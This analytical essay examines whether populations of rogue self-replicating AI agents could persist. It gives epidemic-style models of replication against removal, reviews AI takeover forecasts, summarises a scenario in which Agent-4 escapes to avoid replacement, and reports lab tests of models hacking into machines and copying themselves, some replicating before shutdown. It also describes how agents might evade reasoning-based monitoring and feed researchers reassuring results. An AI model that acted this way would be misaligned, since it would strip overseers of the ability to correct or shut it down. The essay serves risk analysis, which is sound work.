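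Finally, the balance has to survive changes on both sides. Owners replace insecure devices and companies patch their software, which could deprive a seemingly permanent population of the machines it needs. Small models also keep improving, which could let rogue agents use machines that were previously out of reach. Rogue agents could remain endemic even if their numbers rose and fell considerably, as long as neither side gained a decisive advantage. Ordinary malware has remained endemic for decades, but its abilities have grown only as fast as people could write it. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that the threat it describes will become more serious as models improve, and perhaps eventually merge with the wider danger of rogue models that carry their own weights. The paper's comparison with viruses may therefore apply only to the early years.

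## The case that a bounded population would not stay bounded

A population of rogue agents can stay at a steady level only while defenders keep pace with it. The people most worried about rogue AI doubt that defenders can, and expect any coexistence to end when the agents become too capable to hold back.

Segerie and Gedeon made an early version of this case in *We Might Be Dropping the Ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), arguing that once AI systems can replicate reliably, losing control of them becomes permanent. A company can usually withdraw a faulty product or retrain a badly behaved model, but it can't do either to copies it can't find. Each later loss of control would add to the existing population.

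But "permanent" can describe either the presence of rogue agents or the loss of human control. People might never get rid of the agents and still run their own affairs, as they do with the common cold. The outcome would be terminal only if the agents or the damage they did ended human control for good, which reliable replication doesn't guarantee.

### Forecasts of an AI that nobody could stop

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research warned in 2026 that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to shut down. He was more cautious in *All Compute Is Food*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People often ask him why nobody could just unplug such a system. He said an AI with superhuman hacking skills might be running on a million computers, and stopping it might mean shutting down the internet. He thought this might be possible, though "pretty terrifying".

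Ladish also said that to control the world, AI agents would have to run their whole physical supply chain, from mines to chip factories, or control the people who run it. They would also have to prevent anyone from interfering. An AI hidden on a million computers has not met any of these conditions, so it could be impossible to remove without unacceptable sacrifices and still be far from ruling anyone.

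Dario Amodei's botnet forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) has a similar gap. He starts from the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and asks what would happen if a swarm had greater capabilities but "a similar level of misalignment", meaning that its goals were about as far from what its developers wanted. He worries that such a swarm could seize the whole internet by some time between March and September 2027.

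Amodei worries about what a swarm could do but gives no probability that one will do it. His worry depends on capabilities continuing to rise quickly while misalignment stays about the same. He has some grounds for expecting the rise, because he reports that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly by helping to build its successors. Misalignment is harder to predict. The July attack gave every developer a strong reason to work on it, and Amodei's essay is a plan for gaining time to do so.

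Amodei puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is less than one per cent of what the world produces in a year, so civilization could bear the loss. He is more concerned about later damage, which he expects to keep increasing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails. On this view, the botnet would remain a chronic problem only if the models behind it stopped improving.

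Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, is more pessimistic. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months. By takeover he means that AI systems would be in control as humans are today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen fighting the US military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at roughly 50%. He acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular number.

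According to Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. Critics who blame the attack on negligence could reply that those two missing features are most of what makes something a takeover attempt.

Christiano's warning also doesn't depend on an endemic population, because the swarm he fears could come directly from an AI company's own computers. If he is right about the timing, the world could go from isolated incidents to a takeover attempt with no period of coexistence.

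### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) describes in detail how an endemic phase might begin and end. It branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly powerful systems named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

Ånestrand imagines that in early 2026 developers build the first AI able to copy itself around the cloud. The first wave of rogue agents follows about six months later, when somebody releases a capable enough open-weight model. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately send copies out to multiply, usually with some cryptocurrency to start with. By November 2026 about 100,000 agents are running, with the following aims.

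| Aim | Share | Number | Typical activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | Legal and illegal work, which mostly pays for more computing power |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Propaganda, espionage and attacks on infrastructure, with money from governments at the start |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | Anything from helping people to spreading a particular message |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Attacks on power grids, water plants and ports, most of which fail |

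The money-makers dominate because many get a head start from human backers and because they concentrate on growth. Many still send their backers some of the income, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody controls them any longer. The cyberwarfare agents are a more doubtful case, because agents that a government could still switch off would be a secret weapon rather than a rogue population. The true count might therefore be nearer 80,000.

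Destructive agents remain a small share of the population because defenders target them first. The share never falls to zero, since agents with other aims keep turning destructive. If the share stayed at 3 per cent, their number would grow from 3,000 in November 2026 to 51,000 by the middle of 2027, when Ånestrand puts the whole population at 1.7 million.

Governments in the scenario can't remove all the agents because there are too many, and shutting down most data centres would cost the economy too much. They concentrate on the most harmful agents and begin to monitor computing power. Later they make cloud companies check their customers' identities, and many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue agent. The agents get around the checks by hacking, by inventing identities, or by paying, deceiving and threatening people. A few countries welcome the extra labour.

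Ånestrand explains especially well why defenders might not cooperate. In his scenario, cloud companies earn a lot from rogue customers, so they oppose the identity checks. One company notices that a very capable AI is probably running on its machines. The AI is Agent-2, which the US government has deployed for cyberwarfare. Reporting it would probably lead the authorities to confiscate it without compensation, so the company or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access on the dark web. Within a month of Agent-2's deployment, anyone with enough computing power can run it. It replaces most of the older rogue agents, and the rogue population grows to about a million in early 2027.

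This growth would not continue indefinitely. Ånestrand uses "saturation" for the point where bottlenecks make further growth difficult, which is close to what ecologists mean by carrying capacity. The population hasn't reached saturation by November 2026, but growth slows in the following months. If "early 2027" means April and "mid-2027" means July, the number of agents doubles about every six weeks over the winter and then only about every four months. A reply that appears to be Ånestrand's, in the comments under a copy of *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* on the forum LessWrong, puts the limit at a few million agents at most because Agent-2 is so large.

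So the number of agents would probably have levelled off even in this scenario. The endemic phase ends because of a much stronger system. In October 2027 Agent-4 realises that OpenBrain is about to replace it with a safer AI. It escapes, copies itself rapidly and starts to develop a successor, Agent-5. In response, the United States and China jointly build Consensus-1, a superintelligence that does what people want, and introduce secure hardware that denies rogue agents computing power. Agent-5 has fewer resources than its opponents, but a fight could destroy both sides, so they negotiate a treaty that gives Agent-5 territory in space.

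Humanity survives, although it then relies on superintelligent systems to uphold the treaty, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as keeping control. The ending also weakens Segerie and Gedeon's claim of permanence. By early 2028 the two governments are closing off the computing power that kept rogue agents running, which they couldn't do in 2026. But they have a superintelligence's help, and an emergency forces them to cooperate.

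### How the dates compare with events

Ånestrand published the scenario in May 2025, and several of his dates have passed. His date for the first AI able to replicate was roughly right if laboratory tests count. The open-weight models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* copied themselves onto deliberately vulnerable machines in 6 to 33 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which copied an open-weight model instead of itself, succeeded in 81 per cent.

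Ånestrand's population forecast was wrong, or at least early. By the start of December 2026 nobody had confirmed even a small self-sustaining population, let alone 100,000 agents. One that large could hardly have gone unnoticed, because at the one to two dollars an hour that Palisade gives for a suitable chip, 100,000 copies would run up bills of $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day, whether or not anyone paid them. He also expected a brief public panic and government teams hunting the agents.

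Progress inside the AI companies seems to have been faster than he expected. In his version of 2026, even the leading companies' internal models speed up research only marginally. Amodei's account of summer 2026 is very different, but he runs one of those companies, and outsiders can't easily check what he reports.

Together, these two errors make the delay less reassuring. In Ånestrand's scenario, weaker rogue agents spread for more than a year before Agent-4 escapes, and in that time governments learn to track them, set up monitoring and become willing to cooperate. If rogue agents arrive later than he expected and powerful models arrive sooner, the world may get much less practice before it faces something like Agent-4.

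### Routes from a chronic condition to a terminal one

A lasting population of rogue AIs could lead to the end of civilization in at least four ways. It could grow enormously, provoke a war or a collapse, acquire better models, or give a stronger AI something it needs. These routes rest on different premises, some much weaker than others.

A growing population would be dangerous only if the carrying capacity kept rising and the population could use its size to gain control. Ladish gives a good reason to think the capacity could rise even if nobody added machines. He compares AI models to early humans, who could eat few of the things around them until they learned to cook. "All compute is food," he says, but current models can't make much use of an ordinary computer's processor. More capable models might divide their work among many weak machines. They might also rewrite a household's software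 to run more efficiently and use the computing power this saved, so the owner wouldn't notice.

It is much less clear how numbers alone would give the agents control. Several million scamming agents would still rely on people to run power stations and make chips, and if they badly damaged the economy, they would also damage their own supply of machines. Computing power may also limit their numbers more tightly as models improve, if better models need more of it per copy.

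The agents' wealth might matter more than their numbers. Ladish thinks people may pass laws that let AI agents own property, and that agents smarter than humans could then legally acquire most of the world's capital and pay people to maintain their data centres. He describes this as a complete takeover with "not a single shot fired". In Ånestrand's scenario, several hundred thousand rogue agents campaign for AI rights alongside a few million people, and 20 per cent of the public comes to support legal rights for AIs.

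People may need little persuading to help an AI spread. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, recalled an account from about a year earlier of users who had become closely attached to a chatbot's persona and posted prompts online to make other models behave the same way. Ladish said the model had no plan to recruit them, but the personas that spread were the ones most inclined to spread their values.

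Even so, agents could take over through wealth only if they outcompeted both people and legal AI services, and if lawmakers granted them property rights and never managed to withdraw those rights. Rogue agents would start at a disadvantage because they have to hide. AI systems that companies own and run legally could bring about the same result sooner, so this danger has little to do with whether rogue AI is endemic.

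For rogue agents to cause a war, one government would have to blame another for something the agents did and retaliate with force. Ladish worries that the United States and China could each become paranoid that the other had secretly broken into its systems. Rogue agents would add to the confusion. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments like using AI agents for cyberwarfare partly because the attacks are hard to trace. But governments have lived with anonymous cyberattacks for decades without going to war over them, and in Ånestrand's scenario the constant crises eventually bring the United States and China closer together.

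A collapse would have to be so severe that people could never recover. In Ånestrand's scenario, the worst disaster before Agent-4 escapes is an engineered pandemic in August 2027, and he leaves open whether it came from a terrorist group or from careless research. The terrorist group is working with a small cluster of Agent-2 copies. If the group can still switch the copies off, they aren't rogue, and the group could have bought the same weights in a world with no rogue population. Leaked weights are the main cause of this danger, and rogue agents add to it mostly by giving more people a reason to trade in them and by offering to help terrorists.

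Better models are a more serious threat because the population could become more dangerous without growing. Ånestrand's agents can do little to improve themselves beyond fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) and rewriting the software around the model. The population still becomes far more capable within months because Agent-2 leaks and replaces them. Its abilities therefore depend mainly on the best model that anyone has leaked, stolen or released. The danger would not grow this way if companies guarded their weights well and governments restricted the most capable open-weight releases. It might not grow either if defenders always had better models.

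Ladish thinks defenders could probably hold on for a while. If progress is gradual, he expects agents to be superhuman at some kinds of hacking but still poor at long-term planning, while people keep an advantage in strategy and coordination. AI worms might then take over poorly secured machines, but not many well-defended ones. That would be very close to an endemic condition, but he expects it to last only until models surpass people at strategy. If models improve very suddenly, he thinks it would be "game over pretty fast". Defenders would have stronger models by then too, but they would need to be able to trust them.

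The last route requires a stronger AI with dangerous goals and rogue agents that have something it lacks. According to Ladish, that could be privacy. Most of the world's useful computing power belongs to AI companies, whose staff monitor their models. Labenz, who had recently attended a meeting about AI systems that improve themselves, said that reading the models' written reasoning was perhaps the companies' main safeguard. A few thousand copies running outside these companies could plan without anyone reading their reasoning. Ladish thinks they might then break back into an AI company and take over its monitoring, so that researchers saw only reassuring results.

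This argument against safe coexistence is the hardest to answer, because a few thousand agents would fit easily within a population that everyone considered bounded and tolerable. But agents whose main aim is to earn money might have no reason to help a stronger AI unless it paid them or took over their machines, and the stronger AI might not need them. In Ånestrand's outline, the existing rogue agents play no part in Agent-4's escape, and an AI that could get out of a company's data centre could probably set up its own unmonitored copies. Clearing the internet of weaker agents would then do little to stop it, and much more would depend on how well the company guarded its own computers.

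## When a population of agents can sustain itself

Rogue agents can last only if they make new copies at least as fast as they lose old ones. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, include this condition in their account of how an AI agent could become independent of its owner. At the lowest of their four levels, a person pays for everything and can end the agent by stopping one process. One level up, the agent earns enough to cover its costs, but it still runs on a single host, which can shut it down however much money it holds. At the next level it can start copies on other hosts, so that a whole family of copies has to disappear before the agent does. The family can persist when

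spawn rate > takedown rate

The spawn rate is how fast new copies come online, and the takedown rate is how fast existing ones disappear. At the top level, the agents also revise their methods as companies change their rules.

A copy counts only if it runs long enough to copy itself. If an agent launches ten copies a week and nine crash or lose their money before then, it has in effect launched one. Qu and colleagues give no value for either rate. They also set no upper limit on population size, so their condition can't show where a population would level off.

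### Adding a ceiling

Ecologists have long used a simple equation for animals that colonise patches of habitat, and it suits programs that colonise machines:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

N is the number of copies running, t is time in days, and dN/dt is the speed at which N changes. The birth rate, b, is the number of working copies that each copy makes per day while free machines are plentiful. K is the carrying capacity. The removal rate, d, is the share of running copies lost per day from any cause. (The d in dN/dt is only calculus notation and has nothing to do with removal.)

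The factor 1 − N/K is the share of places still free. When copies fill half the places, each copy makes new ones at only half its best speed, because half of its attempts find no room. The population stops changing when gains equal losses, which means that b(1 − N/K) = d. Solving for N gives the steady level, N*:

N* = K(1 − d/b)

If b is no larger than d, there is no steady level above zero, and the population dwindles away from any starting size.

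A copy lasts 1/d days on average, so while there is plenty of room it makes b/d new copies in its lifetime. Epidemiologists call the same quantity for a disease its reproduction number. A population can sustain itself if b/d is above one, which is Qu and colleagues' condition applied to a population that is still small. At the steady level, copies are made and lost at the same rate.

In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive a formula of the same form for computer viruses, assuming that every machine has about the same number of links to others. In their model, a cured machine can catch the virus again, just as a place in the equation becomes free again when a copy disappears.

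The population's steady size depends on the ratio of its loss rate, d, to its copying rate, b. If a replicator copies itself half as often to avoid notice and this also halves its loss rate, its population ends up the same size but takes twice as long to get there. If the slower copying cuts its loss rate by more than half, the population ends up larger.

### A worked example

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. Suppose it doubles every five days when nobody opposes it. Then b is (ln 2)/5, or about 0.139 per day. Five days is a reasonable guess for the kind of hardware they tested. According to Tom's Hardware, a model with 26 billion parameters would take 71 to 150 hours (about three to six days) to get itself running on new machines at the speed Zhou and Freeman measured on cheap television boxes. This excludes the time needed to find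 the machines and break into them.

For the removal rate, the Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* ("Anthropic warns") reports that internet providers cleaned up 92 per cent of the Mirai botnet in 14 days. If they worked at a constant rate and 8 per cent remained at the end, d was 0.18 a day. (Because the losses compound, that leaves about 16.5 per cent fewer copies after each full day.)

At those two rates, the rogue population dies out, because a copy on average lasts five and a half days and makes only 0.77 successors in that time. But the population halves only about every 17 days, so 100,000 copies would take some nine months to disappear, and the providers would have to keep up the same effort throughout.

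If they worked half as fast, d would be 0.09. A copy would then last 11 days and make about 1.5 successors, and the population would settle at 35 per cent of K. The table lists the steady level for some other combinations.

| Unopposed doubling time | 92% cleaned in 14 days | 92% cleaned in 28 days | 92% cleaned in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 22% of K | 61% of K | 88% of K |
| 5 days | Dies out | 35% of K | 80% of K |
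| 10 days | Dies out | Dies out | 60% of K |

Uncertainty about a single model's doubling time is enough to change the outcome. If the 26-billion-parameter model doubled every 71 hours, it would survive the 14-day clean-up at about 23 per cent of capacity, but if it doubled every 150 hours, it would die out.

The equation also assumes that defenders remove the same share of copies however many there are, but a real security team can handle only so many cases a day. Suppose K is 100,000, the agents double every five days when unopposed, and defenders can remove up to 2,500 copies a day. If they start when fewer than about 24,000 copies are running, they can eliminate the population, because the agents make fewer than 2,500 new copies a day. If they start later, the population settles at about 76,000. A team that could remove 3,500 a day would eliminate a population of any size. This example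 is optimistic because it assumes that the last few copies are as easy to find as the first thousand. Even so, it shows that the same agents facing the same defenders could either die out or become endemic, depending on when removal began.

### Networks that never clean up

An average removal rate can wrongly imply extinction. Suppose nine-tenths of the vulnerable machines are on networks with a removal rate of 0.2, and the other tenth are on networks that remove no copies. The average is 0.18, the same as in the 14-day clean-up, and the equation again gives extinction. But if copies can spread freely between the two kinds of network, the population settles permanently at about 22 per cent of capacity.

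The neglected networks fill completely and keep reinfecting the well-run ones, where copies hold about 13 per cent of the places at any time. Because the well-run networks are so much larger, they would contain more than half of all running copies, and anyone who only counted infections might mistake them for the source.

The error comes from averaging removal rates when the reproduction number depends on how long copies last. A refuge can sustain the population even if copies there are eventually removed. If copies last five days on nine-tenths of the machines and 50 days on the rest, they last 9.5 days on average. At 0.139 new copies a day, each copy makes about 1.3 successors, so the population persists even though the average removal rate, about 0.18 a day, is higher than the copying rate.

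Refuges like this are easy to find. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, told Scripps News in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that owners have no way to patch many cheap devices. They can fix a home router only by replacing it. If people do that every five years, about 0.05 per cent of infected routers would go out of use each day. Power cuts and breakdowns would also remove some copies, but nobody would be doing the kind of cleanup that the example requires.

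The Mirai figure can't rule out a refuge, because it fits both a population that dies out and one that may last indefinitely. If the providers cleared infections at a constant rate, the 8 per cent of machines still infected after two weeks would have fallen to 0.6 per cent after four. If those machines belonged to people who ignored every warning, the share would have stayed at 8 per cent.

### The shape of the network

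In the equation, any copy can reach any free machine, but real programs spread along particular links, such as a shared disk or an address book. When Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991, they treated the machines as points on a network.

Two years later, Kephart and White had data from a large group of personal computers. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reports that only a small fraction of known viruses had turned up in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold for an epidemic. The successful ones spread more slowly than exponential growth would predict. They could explain this by people swapping software locally, because a virus that passes among a small circle of people soon meets machines it has already infected.

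An agent in a home network could face the same difficulty. Once it had taken over the television box and the camera, its next target would have to be in another house.

Well-protected businesses had surprisingly few infections. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) points to the value of reporting and responding to viruses centrally within an organization, but households have no central body to do this.

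In later data, the viruses that survived typically infected about one computer in a thousand or fewer, yet they lasted for a long time. This is hard to explain with the equation, because a steady level of one in a thousand requires b to exceed d by only 0.1 per cent. One virus might meet that condition by luck, but it is unlikely that all of them would.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) examined records of 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Many died out in their first two months. The rest faded slowly, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses that infected documents or the start-up sector of a disk, and six to nine months for those that infected program files. Antivirus software that could deal with a new virus usually went on sale within days or weeks of the first report, but many people didn't use it.

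Their explanation was that the internet is a scale-free network, in which most machines have few links and a handful have an enormous number. A virus that would die out among ordinary machines can survive because it keeps reaching these hubs, which pass it on to many others. In simulations with up to 8.5 million machines, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold at all. Even a feeble virus persisted, at a very low level. When the virus spreads weakly, the share of machines infected is roughly

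2e^(−1/(mλ))

Here λ is the rate at which the virus crosses a link, divided by the rate at which machines recover. In their network m was 3, so each machine had six links on average. With λ at 0.044, about one machine in a thousand is infected. If every machine had exactly six links, the virus could survive only if λ were above about 0.167, nearly four times as high.

A rogue population on such a network could therefore be both very hard to clear and very small. Alun Lloyd, who had studied the same problem, objected in eWeek's *Under the Microscope* that the result depends on machines being open to reinfection. According to Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, later work found that viruses can also cause outbreaks without a threshold when recovered machines become immune. But such an outbreak does not last, because it eventually runs out of machines to infect.

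An ordinary worm that relies on one flaw is in that position once people have patched that flaw, but an AI agent might not be. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that devises a separate attack for each machine it meets, so a machine that is safe from one attack may still be open to another. The assumption that Lloyd questioned may fit rogue AI better than it fitted the viruses of the 1990s.

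It is less clear that rogue agents would spread over a scale-free network. The viruses in the 2001 study often travelled by email, along people's contacts. A program that tries internet addresses at random doesn't need hubs and spreads more as the simple equation describes. Hubs probably matter more for text-file replicators, since many copies would use the same few cloud companies. That would help defenders, because concentrating on the best-connected machines can work on a scale-free network, while protecting machines at random fails even when people protect an unrealistically large share of them.

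### Bad luck and shared disasters

Small populations can also die out by chance. At the slower clean-up rate in the worked example, an established population would last, but the descendants of a single founder would die out with probability d/b, or about 65 per cent. With ten founders, the chance that all ten lines die out is 1.4 per cent. Many releases might therefore fail before one succeeded, and a string of failures would be little evidence that the next would fail too.

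The risk that a population dies out by chance falls quickly as the population grows. If there is room for only 20 copies, the same rates give a steady level of seven, and bad luck would end the population after about six months on average. With room for 100 copies, the steady level is 35 and the average time to extinction is more than a century. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations, viruses also survived longer on larger networks.

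These long waits assume that each copy's fate is independent of the others'. Copies of the same agent share their files, their model and often their host, so one event could stop all of them. If such an event came every two years on average, the population would last about that long, whether it had 35 copies or 35,000.

A disaster would have to kill all or nearly all of the agents to end the population. Suppose 35,000 agents are running at the steady level and a forced update kills 99.9 per cent of them. The 35 survivors would double about every two weeks, and the chance that they and all their descendants died out would be less than one in a million. The population would be close to its old size within about six months.

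A patch usually has a weaker effect than that, because it keeps new copies out without removing those already inside. Even if it stopped all new copying, the 35,000 agents would take about four months to disappear at the slower clean-up rate. A model company that refused to serve the agents would immediately stop any that couldn't switch to another company. Neither the patch nor the forced update would reach the neglected networks, where owners install no updates.

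Agents can also share a weakness through their money. Qu and colleagues describe agents that each keep their own wallet, agents that all use one wallet, and agents that pay their developer a share of any surplus. They expect the last two arrangements to appear earlier because the developer profits from them. But if all the agents use one wallet, police can seize it, and the developer can empty it to stop the copying. Agents with separate wallets are safer from both, but developers have the least reason to launch them.

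### How many copies the machines could hold

The best public estimate of K for weight-carrying replicators comes from Anthropic's work on television boxes. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. They then considered Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model.

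All 133,000 copies together would have very little computing power, about as much as 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. Palisade Research puts the price of renting a suitable chip at one to two dollars an hour, so anyone could rent that capacity for between $960 and $1,920 a day. At the 35 per cent level in the worked example, about 46,500 copies would be running on the equivalent of 14 chips. Counting agents therefore exaggerates what such a population could do, at least where that depends on thinking quickly.

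Tom's Hardware calls the comparison "very messy" and gives good reasons to think that even 40 chips is an overestimate. The test boxes shared one local network, so messages between them travelled faster than they would between boxes in different homes. They also had four gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for such cheap devices.

Another of its objections is weaker. It calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at Anthropic's fastest estimated set-up time of 28 hours. But that is the total work, which every new copy would share. Each group of 15 devices also needs only one set-up, so two million devices would hold about 133,000 copies. Starting from one copy, a population would reach that size in about 17 doublings, which takes 85 days at five days each if nobody removes any copies. Removal would slow or stop this growth, but the total amount of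 work wouldn't.

The size of Kimwolf is also an imperfect guide to K. The botnet held two million devices while defenders and rival criminals were already taking them away, so that figure is closer to N* than to K. The number of devices open to attack must have been larger, but a rogue agent would have to compete with others for them.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), the researchers call their estimate of speed and reach rough because it is based on one type of device and one botnet. They also expect household devices to gain computing power and capable models to get smaller. If a capable model needed five boxes instead of the current 15, K would triple with the same number of devices. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found the research unsurprising but noted that nobody had independently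 verified it.

### How many copies the money could support

For an agent that pays its own way, the limit is income. This applies especially to text-file replicators, which use models hosted by someone else. Qu and colleagues give the break-even condition as

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + failed attempts

All the terms cover the same period, such as a week. Inference is the cost of running the model. Tools are outside services that the agent pays to use, and cloud is the rent for servers and storage. Transaction fees are charges for moving cryptocurrency, and the last term covers money wasted on work that goes wrong.

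Qu and colleagues cite one low-cost model that its maker says runs for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That leaves about $32 to cover the other four costs, and if those came to even a fifth of the inference bill, the agent would lose money. The $200 is also one person's report of one week, and people who try this and earn nothing are less likely to post about it. A rogue agent would also need a website willing to pay an account with no person behind it.

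The surplus also limits how fast the agents can multiply. If a parent gives each new copy $168 to cover its first week, it needs about 37 days to save the money. That makes b only 0.027 a day, so the population would die out unless copies lasted more than 37 days on average. In the worked example they lasted 11 days even with the slower clean-up. A parent that gave each copy only $24, enough for one day, could launch one about every five days, but the copy would run out of money unless it found an income on its first day.

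More agents also mean more competition, which limits how many can support themselves. Suppose readers and advertisers would pay $1 million a week for everything rogue agents could write. At a running cost of $168 a week each, that would support about 6,000 agents. If each published as much as the agent in the LinkedIn post, together they would publish 12 million posts a week, and the last million would probably earn little. Halving the cost of inference would double the number of agents that the same income could support.

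More skilled work might pay better, but agents have been unreliable at it. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best systems completed only about 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent earns one fee for every 40 projects it attempts. If each attempt takes five hours at a dollar an hour, that fee must be at least $200 just to pay for the model. Newer models have probably improved on that result.

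Qu and colleagues accept that agents don't yet support themselves for long but consider this only a delay. They argue that an agent could be profitable in one narrow line of work or for part of the year. This is a good point, particularly about text-file replicators, because a copy that stops running costs almost nothing to store. It could be restarted when prices fell, as long as something was still running to restart it.

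Agents on hijacked devices don't pay for inference, but they would earn very little by selling access to their model, the source of income that TechRadar mentions. If the whole Kimwolf-sized fleet does the work of 40 chips, and those chips together rent for at most $1,920 a day, each of its 133,000 copies would earn less than one and a half cents a day. The copies could survive on stolen machines, but they couldn't earn enough to buy better ones.

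### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how often a rogue agent copies itself outside a test network. The estimates of how long it takes to set up a new copy leave out the time needed to break into a machine, and researchers made that step easy in their trials.

The estimate of the removal rate, d, comes from ordinary botnets. Defenders might find AI agents faster, because a model of several gigabytes is conspicuous, or more slowly, because an agent can change its behaviour when something stops working. In the worked example, a 30 per cent error in d is enough to change the result from the population dying out to it surviving.

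Evidence about income is just as thin. Qu and colleagues found no thorough benchmark that measures both what an agent earns and what it spends. No one knows how many rogue agents would share the same host, model or wallet, though this determines whether one disaster could end them all.

How long copies survive in the worst-defended places may matter most, because a small refuge can sustain a population that would otherwise die out. Researchers could learn a good deal about this now by tracking ordinary malware on neglected home networks for a year after a clean-up and recording how many of the infections remaining after two weeks were still there at the end.

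## What agents have so far shown they can do

Researchers have counted and timed agents copying themselves in laboratories, but nobody has timed a rogue agent spreading across the open internet. The laboratory tests differ mainly in how much help the agent gets. In some it already has access to the next machine, and in others it has to break in, usually to a machine the researchers have made easy to enter. The accidents of 2026 add some evidence about machines that nobody had prepared for a test.

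### Testing each ability separately

RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting the model's weights out of a company's storage, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there for a long time. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups. When the institute published it in 2025, it concluded that the leading models posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves, although they completed many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

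Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 task groups, according to Palisade Research's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 7 per cent of attempts would pass about half its tasks. This is a fair test of an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the abilities of one whose first failure alerts the machine's owner.

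Palisade's paper also cites later figures from the UK AI Security Institute, in which success at replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute warned that a model able to do each part of replication might still fail at the whole task. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time will complete all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, unless it notices its mistakes and corrects them. The models are weak at installing copies and keeping access, the two abilities that a lasting population of rogue agents needs most.

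### Copying onto a machine that is already open

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier tested every step except the break-in. In December 2024 they reported on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, each with about 70 billion parameters. They connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, and told it to replicate. Over ten trials, one model produced a separate, working copy 50 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. With so few trials, a model that succeeds five times might have a true success rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent.

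The Fudan researchers also tried two harder versions. In one, the agent had to detect an impending shutdown and copy itself before it happened. In the other, it had to give its copy the same instruction to replicate, so the chain of copies could in principle continue indefinitely. The agents often got past missing files and software conflicts without help, sometimes by stopping other programs or restarting the machine. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science covered it.

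In March 2025 the same group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, in which 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves. A model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 per cent of the time. So by early 2025, moderately sized models that anyone could download were able to copy themselves if someone gave them a machine to copy onto.

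That condition matters less for agents that people release on purpose, because a hobbyist who wants to start a population can rent the first few machines and hand them over. The agent has to find its own machines only when those run out.

### Breaking in before copying

Palisade's May 2026 study also tested whether agents could break into another machine and install a working AI model there. The researchers put an agent on one simulated machine, told it to do this on a second, and repeated the test more than 1,000 times with different models and instructions. A run counted as a success only if the newly installed model answered questions.

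The three Claude models in the table run only on companies' servers, so they could not copy their own weights. They installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | What it copied | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy | Working copies, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% | 14% |
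| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% | 27% |

The success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6 in nine months. Each figure comes from 36 runs, but the difference is too large to be chance, since the plausible range is roughly 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and roughly 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4.

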